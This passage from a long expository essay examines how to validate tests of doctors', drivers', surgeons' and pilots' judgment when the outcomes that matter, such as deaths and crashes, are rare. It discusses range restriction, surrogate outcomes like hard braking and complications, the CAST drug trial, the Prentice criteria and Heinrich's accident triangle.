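About 16,000 of these hospitalizations ended in death within seven days, far more events than any of the driving studies had. An 8 percent reduction from the seven-day death rate of 3.5 percent is about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. At 30 days the relative reduction is much smaller, but the absolute reduction is about the same, because 3.5 percent of the 8.8 percent death rate is also about 3 deaths per 1,000. The high scorers' patients therefore do not seem to have died just a few weeks later instead, though this is only suggestive because the 30-day interval nearly reaches zero.

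The exam tests medical knowledge, and a knowledgeable doctor can still have poor judgment. Of the results, the extra consultations come closest to showing judgment, because judgment includes knowing when to call a specialist. But the difference is small, and some consultations are unnecessary.

Supervisors' milestone ratings predicted none of the outcomes, although they cover competencies from medical knowledge to professionalism and might seem better suited than the exam to capturing judgment. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7 percent higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, with an interval from 5.2 percent lower to 10.6 percent higher. That rules out a benefit as large as the exam's 8 percent, but not one of 5 percent. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which is what the exam tests, showed no association.

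One likely reason is leniency. Gray and colleagues used ratings from the end of training. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) note in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* that program directors may mistake the recommended level for a graduation requirement. Chen and colleagues used ratings from six months earlier because those vary more. The share of patients giving the best overall score was later 3.5 percentage points higher for doctors with higher communication ratings (interval 2.0 to 5.1). The studies they review found conflicting results for deaths and complications after surgery. The ratings appear to contain some information about later performance, but the evidence that they identify doctors whose patients die is poor.

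Gray and other researchers on the hospitalist study work for ABIM, which runs the exam. In ABIM's announcement, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), coauthor Bruce Landon said that the exams measure "knowledge that directly translates into improved outcomes for patients," which an association can't establish. Brateanu, Auron and colleagues discussed the study in a letter to JAMA, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (2024), and Gray and Landon replied there.

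Research on the USMLE, the earlier exam that US doctors must pass for a license, has found similar results. Norcini and colleagues had found that each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 5.51 percent lower odds of death in Pennsylvania hospitals. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data with a model that separates the effects of doctors and hospitals. Among 150,907 patients, 4,021 of whom died, the reduction in odds was 6 percent (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.89 to 0.99). Because both analyses use the same hospital records, the second checks the method but does not independently replicate the finding.

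The USMLE studies also come from the body that runs the exam, the National Board of Medical Examiners. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique of Norcini's paper on a medical education blog, objects that nobody else has every doctor's scores, so outsiders can't check whether a slightly different analysis would change the answer. It cites an exercise in which 29 research teams analyzed the same data set on soccer referees and got odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. This seems to me a stronger objection than where the authors work, and giving outside researchers access to the data would largely answer it.

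ABIM has since repeated its study with more than 4,000 hospitalists who took a different test, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which is open-book and has up to 30 questions every three months (ABIM, 2025). Hospitalists in the top quarter of scores had 4.1 fewer patient deaths within seven days per 1,000 hospitalizations than those in the bottom quarter. But the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors took the assessment. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* criticizes this timing, the size of the effect (which it calls "pure noise"), and the reliance on doctors who had chosen to enroll.

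The timing rules out any claim that taking the assessment makes doctors safer. It matters less if the claim is only that scores indicate which doctors are safer, though a validator would still prefer to have the scores first. The interval given by Sensible Medicine runs from 0.5 to 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, so the difference is uncertain, but chance alone doesn't explain it well. The second and third quarters did almost as well as the top one, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. If that pattern is real, the assessment identifies a weaker group but hardly separates the rest, which would make it better suited to pass-or-fail decisions than to ranking.

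### When the test decides whose outcomes count

The Pennsylvania records contain only doctors who eventually passed the USMLE, so the result shows only that higher scores go with fewer deaths among people who passed. Abulela and colleagues conclude that it supports using the exam for licensing decisions. That conclusion depends on the reasonable extrapolation that people who never passed would have been even more dangerous.

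Statisticians use the term range restriction for the loss of low scorers that shrinks correlations. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, half the candidates fail, and none of those ever drive. The standard deviation of scores among the drivers is then only 0.60 of what it was among all candidates. A standard correction estimates the correlation for everyone:

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those who passed, and u is the standard deviation among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. If r is 0.30 and u is 1.66, the corrected correlation is 0.46. If only 10 percent fail, u is 1.18 and the same r is corrected to 0.35, so a test that excludes few people lowers the observed correlation only slightly.

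The correction assumes that the trend above the pass mark continues unchanged below it, where there are no data, and it suits continuous outcomes better than rare yes-or-no ones. Reporting crash rates by score band avoids the correction. Excluding low scorers doesn't distort the rates in the remaining bands, but it leaves the lowest bands empty, which are the ones the licensing authority most needs to know about.

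Some tests restrict people without excluding them. In Queensland, drivers who fail spend another year barred from carrying peers or driving in the dark, according to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?* by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. SWOV points out that these drivers crashed more despite the restrictions. If so, the 25 percent figure understates how much more they would have crashed with full licenses. The size of the understatement depends on how closely the study's pass mark matched the official one, since only drivers who failed officially would have faced the restrictions.

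A score can also change the outcome for people who pass. US hospitals use USMLE scores to choose trainees, so high scorers may get better training and jobs, and these may be the reason fewer of their patients die. The Sheriff of Sodium suspects that grades in college organic chemistry would predict deaths just as well. The effect of scores on careers makes a test look better than it is, while range restriction makes it look worse, and a validator can't assume that the two cancel out.

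The cleanest remedy is to give the test before it counts, as the Army Air Force did when it sent applicants into pilot training whatever their scores. Similarly, before Victoria made its hazard perception test part of driver licensing, more than 3,000 people took it in the Geelong Trial, which Grayson and Sexton describe. Those who had been in accidents scored worse than those who hadn't. But people may try less hard when nothing depends on the result, and once a test counts, they start practicing for it. For a test already in use, the next best option is to keep each person's first score. A learner who fails three times and then passes has a final score much like anyone else's, and the number of failures made the New South Wales comparison possible.

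### Exposure and shared responsibility

Drivers who cover more miles have more chances to crash. If drivers who fail average 6,000 miles a year, drivers who pass average 8,000, and both groups have the same number of crashes per driver, those who failed crash a third more often per mile. Horswill and colleagues controlled for exposure, but a mile at night with friends in the car is riskier than a mile alone in daylight. The same problem arises in hospitals if the best doctors get the sickest patients. Abulela and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, condition and other illnesses, yet in their final model graduates of foreign medical schools had 17 percent lower odds of losing a patient than US graduates. That difference is larger than the one associated with a standard deviation of exam score. It may reflect tougher selection of foreign graduates, or differences between patients that the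 model didn't adjust for.

Both critics of the medical studies object that one doctor rarely decides whether a patient lives. Colleagues cover shifts, specialists give advice and intensive care units rescue patients. The Sheriff of Sodium thinks that if researchers can't reliably attribute an outcome to one doctor, nothing else about the study matters. I think that is right for judging an individual doctor, but it goes too far for comparing thousands of doctors, because other people's contributions mostly add noise, and noise tends to hide an association instead of creating one. Those contributions could create an association if high scorers have better colleagues. Gray et al. compared doctors within hospitals, which removes part of that problem but not differences between wards or teams.

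Shared responsibility limits how well any test of doctors could predict patient deaths. Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5 percent of the variation in patients' risk of dying to differences between doctors and 12 percent to differences between hospitals. On those figures, even a perfect measure of the doctor would correlate only about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05) with a patient's risk of dying. At a death rate of 2.7 percent, the observed correlation would be only about 0.09, because correlations shrink when the outcome is rare.

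### Records, common scoring and years of waiting

Studies on this scale depend on records that most assessors don't have. The Pennsylvania researchers had to link exam scores to a national register of physicians and a state file of hospital stays that named the attending doctor. Without a shared identifier and wide coverage, a large sample shrinks quickly. Chen and colleagues started with 51,147 trainees, but 46,669 went to work at places that didn't collect the patient survey the study needed, and another 3,129 had too few responses. That left 1,349, or 2.6 percent.

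The scores also have to mean the same thing for everyone. A national exam largely ensures this, but supervisors at different hospitals may use the same rating scale differently. Chen and colleagues had to add a point to every internal medicine rating because that specialty's scale ran from 0 to 4 while the others ran from 1 to 5.

Waiting for outcomes takes years, and the assessment may change in the meantime. Gray's hospitalists finished training from 2016 to 2018, and the results appeared in 2024. *Cohort II* came out more than five years after the British test began, and in 2015 computer-generated clips replaced the filmed ones, according to TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*. In 2022, ABIM introduced a quarterly assessment as an alternative to the exam that doctors took every ten years to stay certified, so evidence about the ten-year exam didn't automatically apply to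 the new assessment. An examiner can reduce this problem by having some candidates answer questions from both versions. This shows whether the new scores rank people in the same way, but not whether the new version predicts deaths equally well.

Even researchers with access to Medicare's records don't rely only on deaths. In July 2026, Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* reported a further study of ABIM's quarterly assessment, by Vandergrift, Landon and others. This time the outcome was how often doctors used low-value services, which do patients little good.

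## Using a more common outcome in place of the rare one

When deaths or serious crashes are too rare to validate an assessment, a validator can count a more common surrogate outcome instead. Surgical patients have complications far more often than they die, and drivers brake hard far more often than they crash.

A surrogate must occur often enough to be useful, which can be checked in advance with the formula for two equal groups. Everyone must also record it the same way. If one hospital logs every wound infection and another logs only the serious ones, the hospital with the more careful records looks worse. Finally, the person being assessed must be able to affect the surrogate. Hospitals record length of stay almost perfectly, but it can depend on whether the patient has help at home, which the surgeon can't affect.

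More frequent events are usually further from the real harm, and more of them have other causes. Suppose low scorers on a hazard perception test have twice as many crashes as high scorers, and also twice as many hard stops caused by noticing a hazard late. But late noticing causes only one in four of the high scorers' hard stops, and the other three have causes that affect both groups equally, such as speed humps and other people's mistakes. For every 4 hard stops among high scorers, low scorers then have 5, with 2 from late noticing and 3 from other causes. The rate ratio is 2 for crashes but only 1.25 for hard stops, which raises the number of events needed from about 65 to about 630. Counting hard stops therefore makes the study easier only if they are more than about ten times as common as crashes.

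Surrogate outcomes are far more common than the rare harm they stand in for, so using them is often worthwhile. But a surrogate that has no connection with the harm is not useful, however many cases there are. Statistical tests can check for that connection, but they need data on at least some of the real outcomes.

### Hard braking and young drivers

The average driver crashes once every ten years, according to Mark Horswill in the University of Queensland's *Perception at the wheel*. Hard braking is much more common. Over 18 months, instruments in the cars of 42 newly licensed American teenagers recorded 36 crashes, 238 near crashes, and hard stops at a rate of 1.71 per 100 miles (Simons-Morton, 2012, *Elevated G-Force Event Rate Analyses*). At that rate, a teenager who drives 5,000 miles makes about 85 hard stops.

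Teenagers who made more hard stops also had more crashes and near crashes, with a correlation of .71. This correlation is less impressive because the two measures partly count the same events. Near crashes made up 87 percent of the combined total, and drivers often escape a near crash by braking hard.

Researchers choose how hard braking must be before it counts, and a stricter threshold gives fewer events that are more closely related to the rare outcome. In *Relationship between hazard-perception-test scores and proportion of hard-braking events* (2019), 33 drivers took a hazard perception test and used a phone app that recorded their braking. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.25 g to 0.6 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). They expected a stricter threshold to strengthen the link with test scores, because a road hump can cause mild braking but a violent stop more often means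 that the driver saw something late. The link did strengthen at stricter thresholds. However, the results at different thresholds are not independent evidence, because they come from the same 33 people and every stop above 0.6 g also counts at every lower threshold.

Hill, Horswill and colleagues (2019) report the main study of this surrogate for young drivers in *Computer-based hazard perception test scores*. They built a new hazard perception test and checked that its scores separated high-risk from lower-risk groups of drivers and agreed with an older test that had predicted crashes. They then fitted young drivers' own cars with dashcams triggered by sudden forces, and counted heavy braking over an extended period of ordinary driving. Drivers who braked heavily more often, relative to the distance they drove, responded more slowly on the test.

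Earlier attempts to compare test scores with real driving relied on an examiner who rode along for one short drive. The examiner could see the driver's age and sex, which could have influenced the rating. A dashcam avoids that bias and records weeks of driving instead of one trip on best behavior. But its record of hard braking doesn't show who was at fault. A driver who stops hard because a child runs out may have reacted very well, while one who never notices the child doesn't brake and adds nothing to the count. Heavy braking is therefore evidence about how early a driver notices hazards, and much weaker evidence about what the driver decides to do after noticing them.

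In *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving*, a later experiment, Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2022) recorded novice drivers for a month, gave a random half of them a six-week online course with over a hundred clips of real crashes, and recorded everyone for two more months. Drivers who took the course did less heavy braking, speeding and over-revving. Over-revving has little to do with spotting hazards, so the course may have made them more careful in general, perhaps because they had watched so many crashes. The experiment is good evidence that training changes how people drive, but it doesn't show whether better hazard perception, the skill the test measures, reduced the heavy braking.

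### Complications and surgeons' skill

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known use of a surrogate outcome to validate an assessment of surgeons. Twenty bariatric surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the intestine. At least 10 fellow surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated each video on several aspects of technical skill from 1 to 5. The average ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8, a wide range for fully trained specialists.

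Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in an externally audited registry. They adjusted complication rates for how high-risk each surgeon's patients were. As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the number of events expected in the two groups combined if each had treated 2,500 patients.

| Outcome | Bottom quarter of skill | Top quarter of skill | Events in 5,000 patients |
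|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% | about 490 |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% | 225 |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 125 |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% | about 8 |

The ratio for deaths is larger than the ratio for complications (5.2 compared with 2.8), but it would rest on about seven deaths in one group and one in the other. One more death among the top surgeons' patients would cut it to about 2.9, while one more complication would barely change the ratio for complications. The difference in deaths was statistically significant (P = 0.01), so chance is not a good explanation for all of it, but its size is very uncertain.

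Complications were more than 60 times as common as deaths. Detecting a 2.8-fold difference in rates takes about 30 events, so a researcher needs about 300 patients when counting complications and over 19,000 when counting deaths. The complication data can therefore support a claim about how much worse the low-rated surgeons' results were, but the death data can show little more than a difference in the same direction.

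Some of these complications were more likely to cause death than others. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists infections, bleeding, leaks, blood clots and kidney failure among the study's outcomes. A bowel leak can kill, while many infections clear up with antibiotics. If most of the extra complications were minor, a ratio of 2.8 would imply little about deaths.

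The number of surgeons is a more serious limit than the number of patients. Each quarter of the ratings contained only five surgeons, so one surgeon can shift the average considerably. If four low-rated surgeons had complication rates of 10 percent and the fifth had a rate of 32.5 percent, with equal caseloads, the average would still be 14.5 percent. Patients of the same surgeon also share that surgeon's habits, nurses and hospital. Ten thousand patients therefore give a precise picture of these 20 surgeons, but 20 surgeons are too few to give more than a rough picture of surgeons in general.

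The surgeons were also volunteers, so those with something to hide could decline. In *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, an interview by Reames (2013), Birkmeyer said that the hardest part was getting surgeons to take part, and credited years of earlier collaboration for their willingness. Each participant also chose which video to send, so it was presumably their best work, as Physician's Weekly remarked. That makes it more surprising that a single video was so informative. But the method might not work as well in licensing, because a surgeon whose career depended on the rating would have a strong incentive to record many operations and submit the best one.

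Practice is another possible explanation. Low-rated surgeons did about 53 gastric bypasses a year and high-rated ones about 157, according to *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, a British registry study. Surgeons may become skillful by operating often, in which case the ratings do measure skill. But hospitals that do many operations may also have more experienced teams, and with 20 surgeons it is hard to separate the surgeon's skill from the team's experience. If caseload predicted complications as well as the ratings did, a licensing board could count operations instead of rating surgeons.

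This is evidence about surgeons' skill, not their judgment, because the raters saw only the key parts of each operation and couldn't tell whether the surgeon should have operated on that patient at all. A test of surgical judgment could use the same design, but it would need its own comparison with complications. It might also need a different surrogate outcome, because a surgeon can lower a complication rate by refusing difficult patients.

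Birkmeyer and colleagues called their findings preliminary, although in the interview Birkmeyer was already suggesting direct applications for the boards that certify surgeons.

### Other operations and later outcomes

Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014), in the letter *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, pointed out that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, and that the finding might not hold for other types of surgery. The finding did not hold for the operation most similar to gastric bypass.

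*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings of 20 Michigan surgeons' bypass videos with complications after sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach but doesn't reroute the intestine. The complication rates were 5.7 percent for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4 percent for the middle half and 5.5 percent for the bottom quarter. Reoperations and readmissions showed no relationship with the ratings either.

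A shortage of patients is an unlikely explanation. At these complication rates, about 500 patients would be enough to detect a ratio as large as the one after bypass, and even the bottom five surgeons averaged 105 bariatric operations a year each. The top-rated surgeons did more than twice as many, so neither a high rating nor a high caseload was associated with fewer sleeve complications. Sleeve gastrectomy is technically easier than bypass, which requires the surgeon to join sections of bowel. A badly made join can leak, so skill probably makes more of a difference in bypass.

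Peer ratings still didn't predict the overall complication rate when raters watched sleeve gastrectomies instead of a different operation. For *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) collected sleeve videos from 25 surgeons and had peers rate them. Higher-rated surgeons tended to have more complications, with a correlation of .21, but with 25 surgeons the confidence interval runs from about −.20 to .56.

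The results were different for particular complications. Bleeding occurred in 0.85 percent of the top quarter's patients and 1.27 percent of the bottom quarter's, and the reoperation rates were 0.24 and 0.92 percent. Obstructions were also rarer for the top quarter. Researchers who test many complications separately will find some differences by luck, but the difference in reoperations (P < 0.0001) is too strong to dismiss as luck. A total that includes complications the surgeon hardly influences can hide a real difference in the few that depend on the surgeon's technical skill.

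Skill may not fully explain those differences. Of the top-rated surgeons, 83 percent reinforced the line of staples that closes the stomach, and the same share checked their work with a camera inside the stomach. None of the bottom-rated surgeons did either. These are choices about how to operate, arguably closer to judgment than to dexterity. A rating of hand movements could predict bleeding mainly because dexterous surgeons also tend to take these precautions.

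The original bypass ratings also did not predict how patients were doing a year later. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) followed 3,631 patients of 20 surgeons. Patients whose surgeons were rated in the top quarter had lost 67.2 percent of their excess weight, compared with 68.5 percent for the bottom quarter. High blood pressure and sleep apnea went away about equally often in both groups. Diabetes went away more often in patients of the low-rated surgeons, 78.8 percent compared with 72.8 percent (P = 0.01). With so many outcomes compared, that difference may reflect chance or differences between the patients rather than the surgeons' skill.

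These patients had bypass operations to lose weight and be healthier. Complications are a reasonable surrogate for the harm surgery can do but a poor one for these benefits, which probably depend more on the operation itself and on what patients do afterward. Scally and colleagues also had results only for patients who came back after a year, so their data exclude anyone who died of an early complication.

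Skill ratings have predicted outcomes better in other kinds of surgery. Stulberg, Huang and Kreutzer (2020), in *Association between surgeon technical skills and patient outcomes*, examined bowel operations and other procedures and found that higher skill went with fewer complications, fewer unplanned reoperations and less death or serious illness. In colon cancer, death is common enough to use as the outcome. The Cancer Letter's *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020) describes a study of 609 patients in which 79 percent of those treated by the five highest-rated surgeons were alive after five years, compared with 55 percent for medium-rated surgeons and 60 percent for low-rated ones. The ratings thus identified an exceptional group but didn't order the other surgeons by patient survival. The top five surgeons also had more than twice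 the caseload of the others.

Skill ratings therefore seem to predict late outcomes only when the surgeon's technique still affects those outcomes. How thoroughly a surgeon removes a tumor can matter years later, while a neat gastric bypass may produce the same weight loss as an adequate one. A licensing board that wanted to use video ratings would have to specify the operation and the outcome, because evidence for one combination wouldn't automatically justify using the ratings for another.

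### Hazardous events that pilots report

Pilots have no registry of near misses comparable to the surgeons' registry of complications, so a researcher may have to ask pilots directly. David Hunter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a set of questions to do this. In *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots* (2002), he used ten of them, asking pilots how often in the past 24 months they had, for example, run dangerously low on fuel, stalled by accident, become lost or flown into cloud without an instrument flight plan. The total is the pilot's score. The reasoning is that most such events end harmlessly, but each one raises the chance of an accident.

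Only 4 percent of the roughly 400 pilots who finished the study had been in an accident. Hunter calculated that this low rate alone would limit any correlation with accidents to about .40. By contrast, 18 percent had flown into cloud without an instrument flight plan, 19 percent had run seriously low on fuel, and 57 percent had turned back or diverted because of weather.

Hunter wanted to know whether pilots get into trouble because they don't see a risk or because they see it and accept it. Hunter measured risk perception by having pilots rate the danger of short scenarios from 1 to 100. Some scenarios were about another pilot, such as one who presses on through a narrowing mountain pass under falling cloud (average rating 97). For others, pilots rated how risky a flight would be if they made it themselves tomorrow. Hunter measured risk tolerance with three computer games. In one, pilots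 repeatedly chose an aircraft from a set of ten that included a defective one. They gained points for each safe flight and lost them all if they picked the defective aircraft. High scorers could win aviation equipment in a prize draw, which gave pilots a reason to take some risks but not to be reckless.

Pilots who rated bad weather as less dangerous for themselves reported more hazardous events, with a correlation of −.20. Ratings of other pilots' situations were almost unrelated to hazardous events, as were results from the games, whose correlations were all between −.02 and −.04.

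Even the −.20 correlation partly reflects differences in flying time. Pilots with more hours had more chances to encounter hazardous events, and they also rated the scenarios as less risky, perhaps correctly, since they were better pilots. Total flying time correlated .37 with hazardous events, more than any of the tests did. When Hunter controlled for flying time and pilots' ratings of everyday risks such as driving, the correlation for weather fell to −.12, which is just over 1 percent of the variation. Rarity can shrink a good test's correlation to that size, but it doesn't explain this result because the hazardous events weren't rare.

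A flaw in the scale may be part of the explanation. A pilot's score goes up for turning back because of bad weather, which is often what good judgment requires, and for making a precautionary landing at another airport. By Hunter's frequency counts, these two items make up nearly 60 percent of all the events pilots reported, and accidents about 1 percent. The items aren't worthless, because a pilot who often diverts may be setting off in weather that a wiser pilot would avoid. But a cautious pilot and a careless one can get the same total, which would weaken its correlation with any test of judgment. Comparing test scores with the separate items, especially flight into cloud, would be more informative than comparing them with the total.

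Hunter also could not check the answers. Pilots took part anonymously and may have forgotten events or preferred not to admit them. They were visitors to an FAA safety website, and of the 642 who completed at least one exercise, 402 reached the end. If the pilots with the poorest judgment are the least likely to recognize a close call, they will score too low on the scale and look safer than they are.

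Hunter concluded that misjudging risk, rather than tolerating it, puts pilots in danger, and that training pilots to recognize risks would reduce accidents far more than trying to change their attitudes. The result for risk tolerance doesn't support so firm a conclusion. Scores on the two weather games correlated only moderately with each other, and hardly at all with scores on the defective-aircraft game, so the games may not have measured risk tolerance well. *Risk tolerance and pilot involvement in hazardous events* (2008) reached the opposite conclusion, that a measure of risk tolerance can predict potential accident involvement among private and other noncommercial pilots. Measures of risk perception may need work too. In *The Flight Risk Perception Scale (FRPS)*, Winter, Truong and Keebler tested a 26-item scale on 490 people, found that the items didn't fit together as intended, and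 cut the scale to 13 items.

Hunter was more careful about the surrogate, and called any link between the tests and accidents tentative until someone had shown how hazardous events relate to real accidents. The study's sample could hardly establish that relationship, since it included about 16 pilots who had been in an accident and could not include any who had died in one.

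## Testing whether the substitute stands for the real outcome

Drivers who have many near misses tend to have more crashes, and a correlation like this is the usual argument for a surrogate outcome. The correlation isn't enough, because something else may cause both. In that case, a change that reduces the surrogate can leave the real outcome unchanged or even make it worse. The best-known example comes from medicine, where researchers tested a very plausible surrogate against deaths.

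### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start too early, in the lower chambers of the heart, are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope that the drugs would also prevent deaths. A pilot study gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. According to the registry entry in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the pilot showed that a large trial was feasible, but it was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

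The full trial began in 1987. As *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, it recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the beats stopped. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned these 1,727 to a drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the surrogate outcome of every patient in the comparison.

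After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The investigators stopped giving patients either drug. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). By the formula for two equal groups, detecting a ratio of 2.5 takes about 37 deaths, so the trial's 89 were more than enough. If the investigators had counted only extra heartbeats, they would have reported that the drugs worked.

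The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. But that alone would have made the two death rates equal. Since the rate was higher on the drugs, the drugs must also have caused harm that counting extra beats didn't reveal.

### The Prentice criteria

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision-making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Researchers usually check the definition through four conditions, listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*:

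1. The treatment affects the true outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The heart drugs met the first three conditions, although they increased deaths instead of reducing them. They failed the fourth. If the drugs had affected deaths only through the extra beats, patients on the drugs would have died less often than patients on placebo.

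To illustrate the fourth condition, suppose 8 percent of drivers who often brake hard crash each year, compared with 4 percent of other drivers. Half of untrained drivers often brake hard, so their overall crash rate is 6 percent. A training course reduces the share who often brake hard to a quarter. If hard braking fully captures the effect of the course, the trained drivers' crash rate should be 5 percent (a quarter of 8 plus three-quarters of 4). If it stays at 6 percent, the course has changed how people brake without reducing their crashes.

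Telling 5 percent from 6 percent takes about 945 crashes, or a year's driving by about 17,000 people. Needing so many crashes is the main practical difficulty with the criteria, because a validator who had them would hardly need a surrogate.

A small study can also seem to satisfy the fourth condition by accident. Researchers often treat it as met if the treatment's effect on the true outcome is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate, but few effects are significant in a study with few deaths. In a large enough study, a surrogate that captures most but not all of an effect would fail the condition, though it might still be useful. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard."

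The same conditions apply to a test of judgment if Z is the test score. Among drivers who make the same number of hard stops, high and low scorers should crash equally often. If low scorers crash more, the test measures something relevant that hard stops don't capture, and a study that uses hard stops in place of crashes may make the test look worse than it is.

### Comparing effects across many trials

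Single trials rarely had the power to check Prentice's fourth condition, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains, so the statistician Marc Buyse and others turned to combining many trials. For each trial i, the researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a_i, and its effect on the true outcome, b_i. They then fit a line through the trials:

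b_i = γ₀ + γ₁a_i + error

If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the true outcome well. Ideally γ₀ is also near zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome.

Each point on this line is a whole trial, whereas an ordinary correlation compares individual patients. Randomization makes the groups within each trial alike, so a common cause such as a damaged heart can't produce the relationship. Predictions from the line can still be wrong when a new treatment works differently from the earlier ones. For example, data on drugs that only suppress extra beats would not have predicted the harm from encainide.

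Researchers who study driving and other accidents don't have a collection of trials like this. Horswill's randomized experiment with an online hazard course measured the effect on heavy braking but not on crashes, so it provides an a_i without a b_i. Most of the evidence on accidents comes from observing how often minor and major ones occur together.

### Minor accidents and disasters

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich concluded from an insurance company's records that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. His work covered around 1,500 organizations, according to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety managers later drew his ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many inferred that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so that preventing the minor ones would prevent a proportionate number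 of deaths.

The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) noted in a journal article that Heinrich's data are no longer available, so nobody can check his figures, and that his definitions of minor and serious injuries are unclear. A later ASSP study of companies in several industries confirmed that less severe injuries are more common but found no constant ratio, so we can't estimate major injuries by multiplying a count of minor ones by 1/29. A more important objection, about causes, came from the safety writer Fred Manuele, who argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from earlier minor incidents.

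Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether each additional incident at a mine in one year raised the odds of a death there the next year. They used records from 2000 to 2012 for 27,446 US mines. The records included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year.

| Each additional incident in the previous year | Odds ratio for a death | After adjusting for hours worked and the other incident types |
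|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | No significant association |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | No significant association |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the raw association seems to come from size, since a mine with more hours worked has more accidents of every kind. Yorio and Moore warn that adjusting for hours could hide part of a real effect. But an unadjusted figure would make any large mine look dangerous, so it is a poor way to judge how well a mine manages danger.

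Events with no injury still predicted deaths after the adjustment, although ordinary injuries did not. The odds ratio was only 1.02 per event, but if the effects multiply, ten more events go with 22 percent higher odds of a death. The likely reason is that these events were serious. US mines must report roof falls, gas explosions, floods and fires that get out of control, even if nobody is hurt. A roof fall in an empty tunnel has much the same cause as one that kills a miner, while a sprained ankle usually has a different cause from a death. When choosing a surrogate, a validator should therefore consider what the event could have led to, as well as how often it occurs.

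An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 showed the danger of ignoring this distinction. It killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP funded an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries before the explosion. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it said BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance."

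EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* describes process safety as preventing leaks, over-pressures, corrosion, equipment failures and similar problems. Handrails and protective gloves reduce personal injuries but don't affect the pressure in a vessel. The injury rate could therefore fall for years while the danger of an explosion stayed the same or grew. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007), summarizing the panel's findings, said that relying on injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence."

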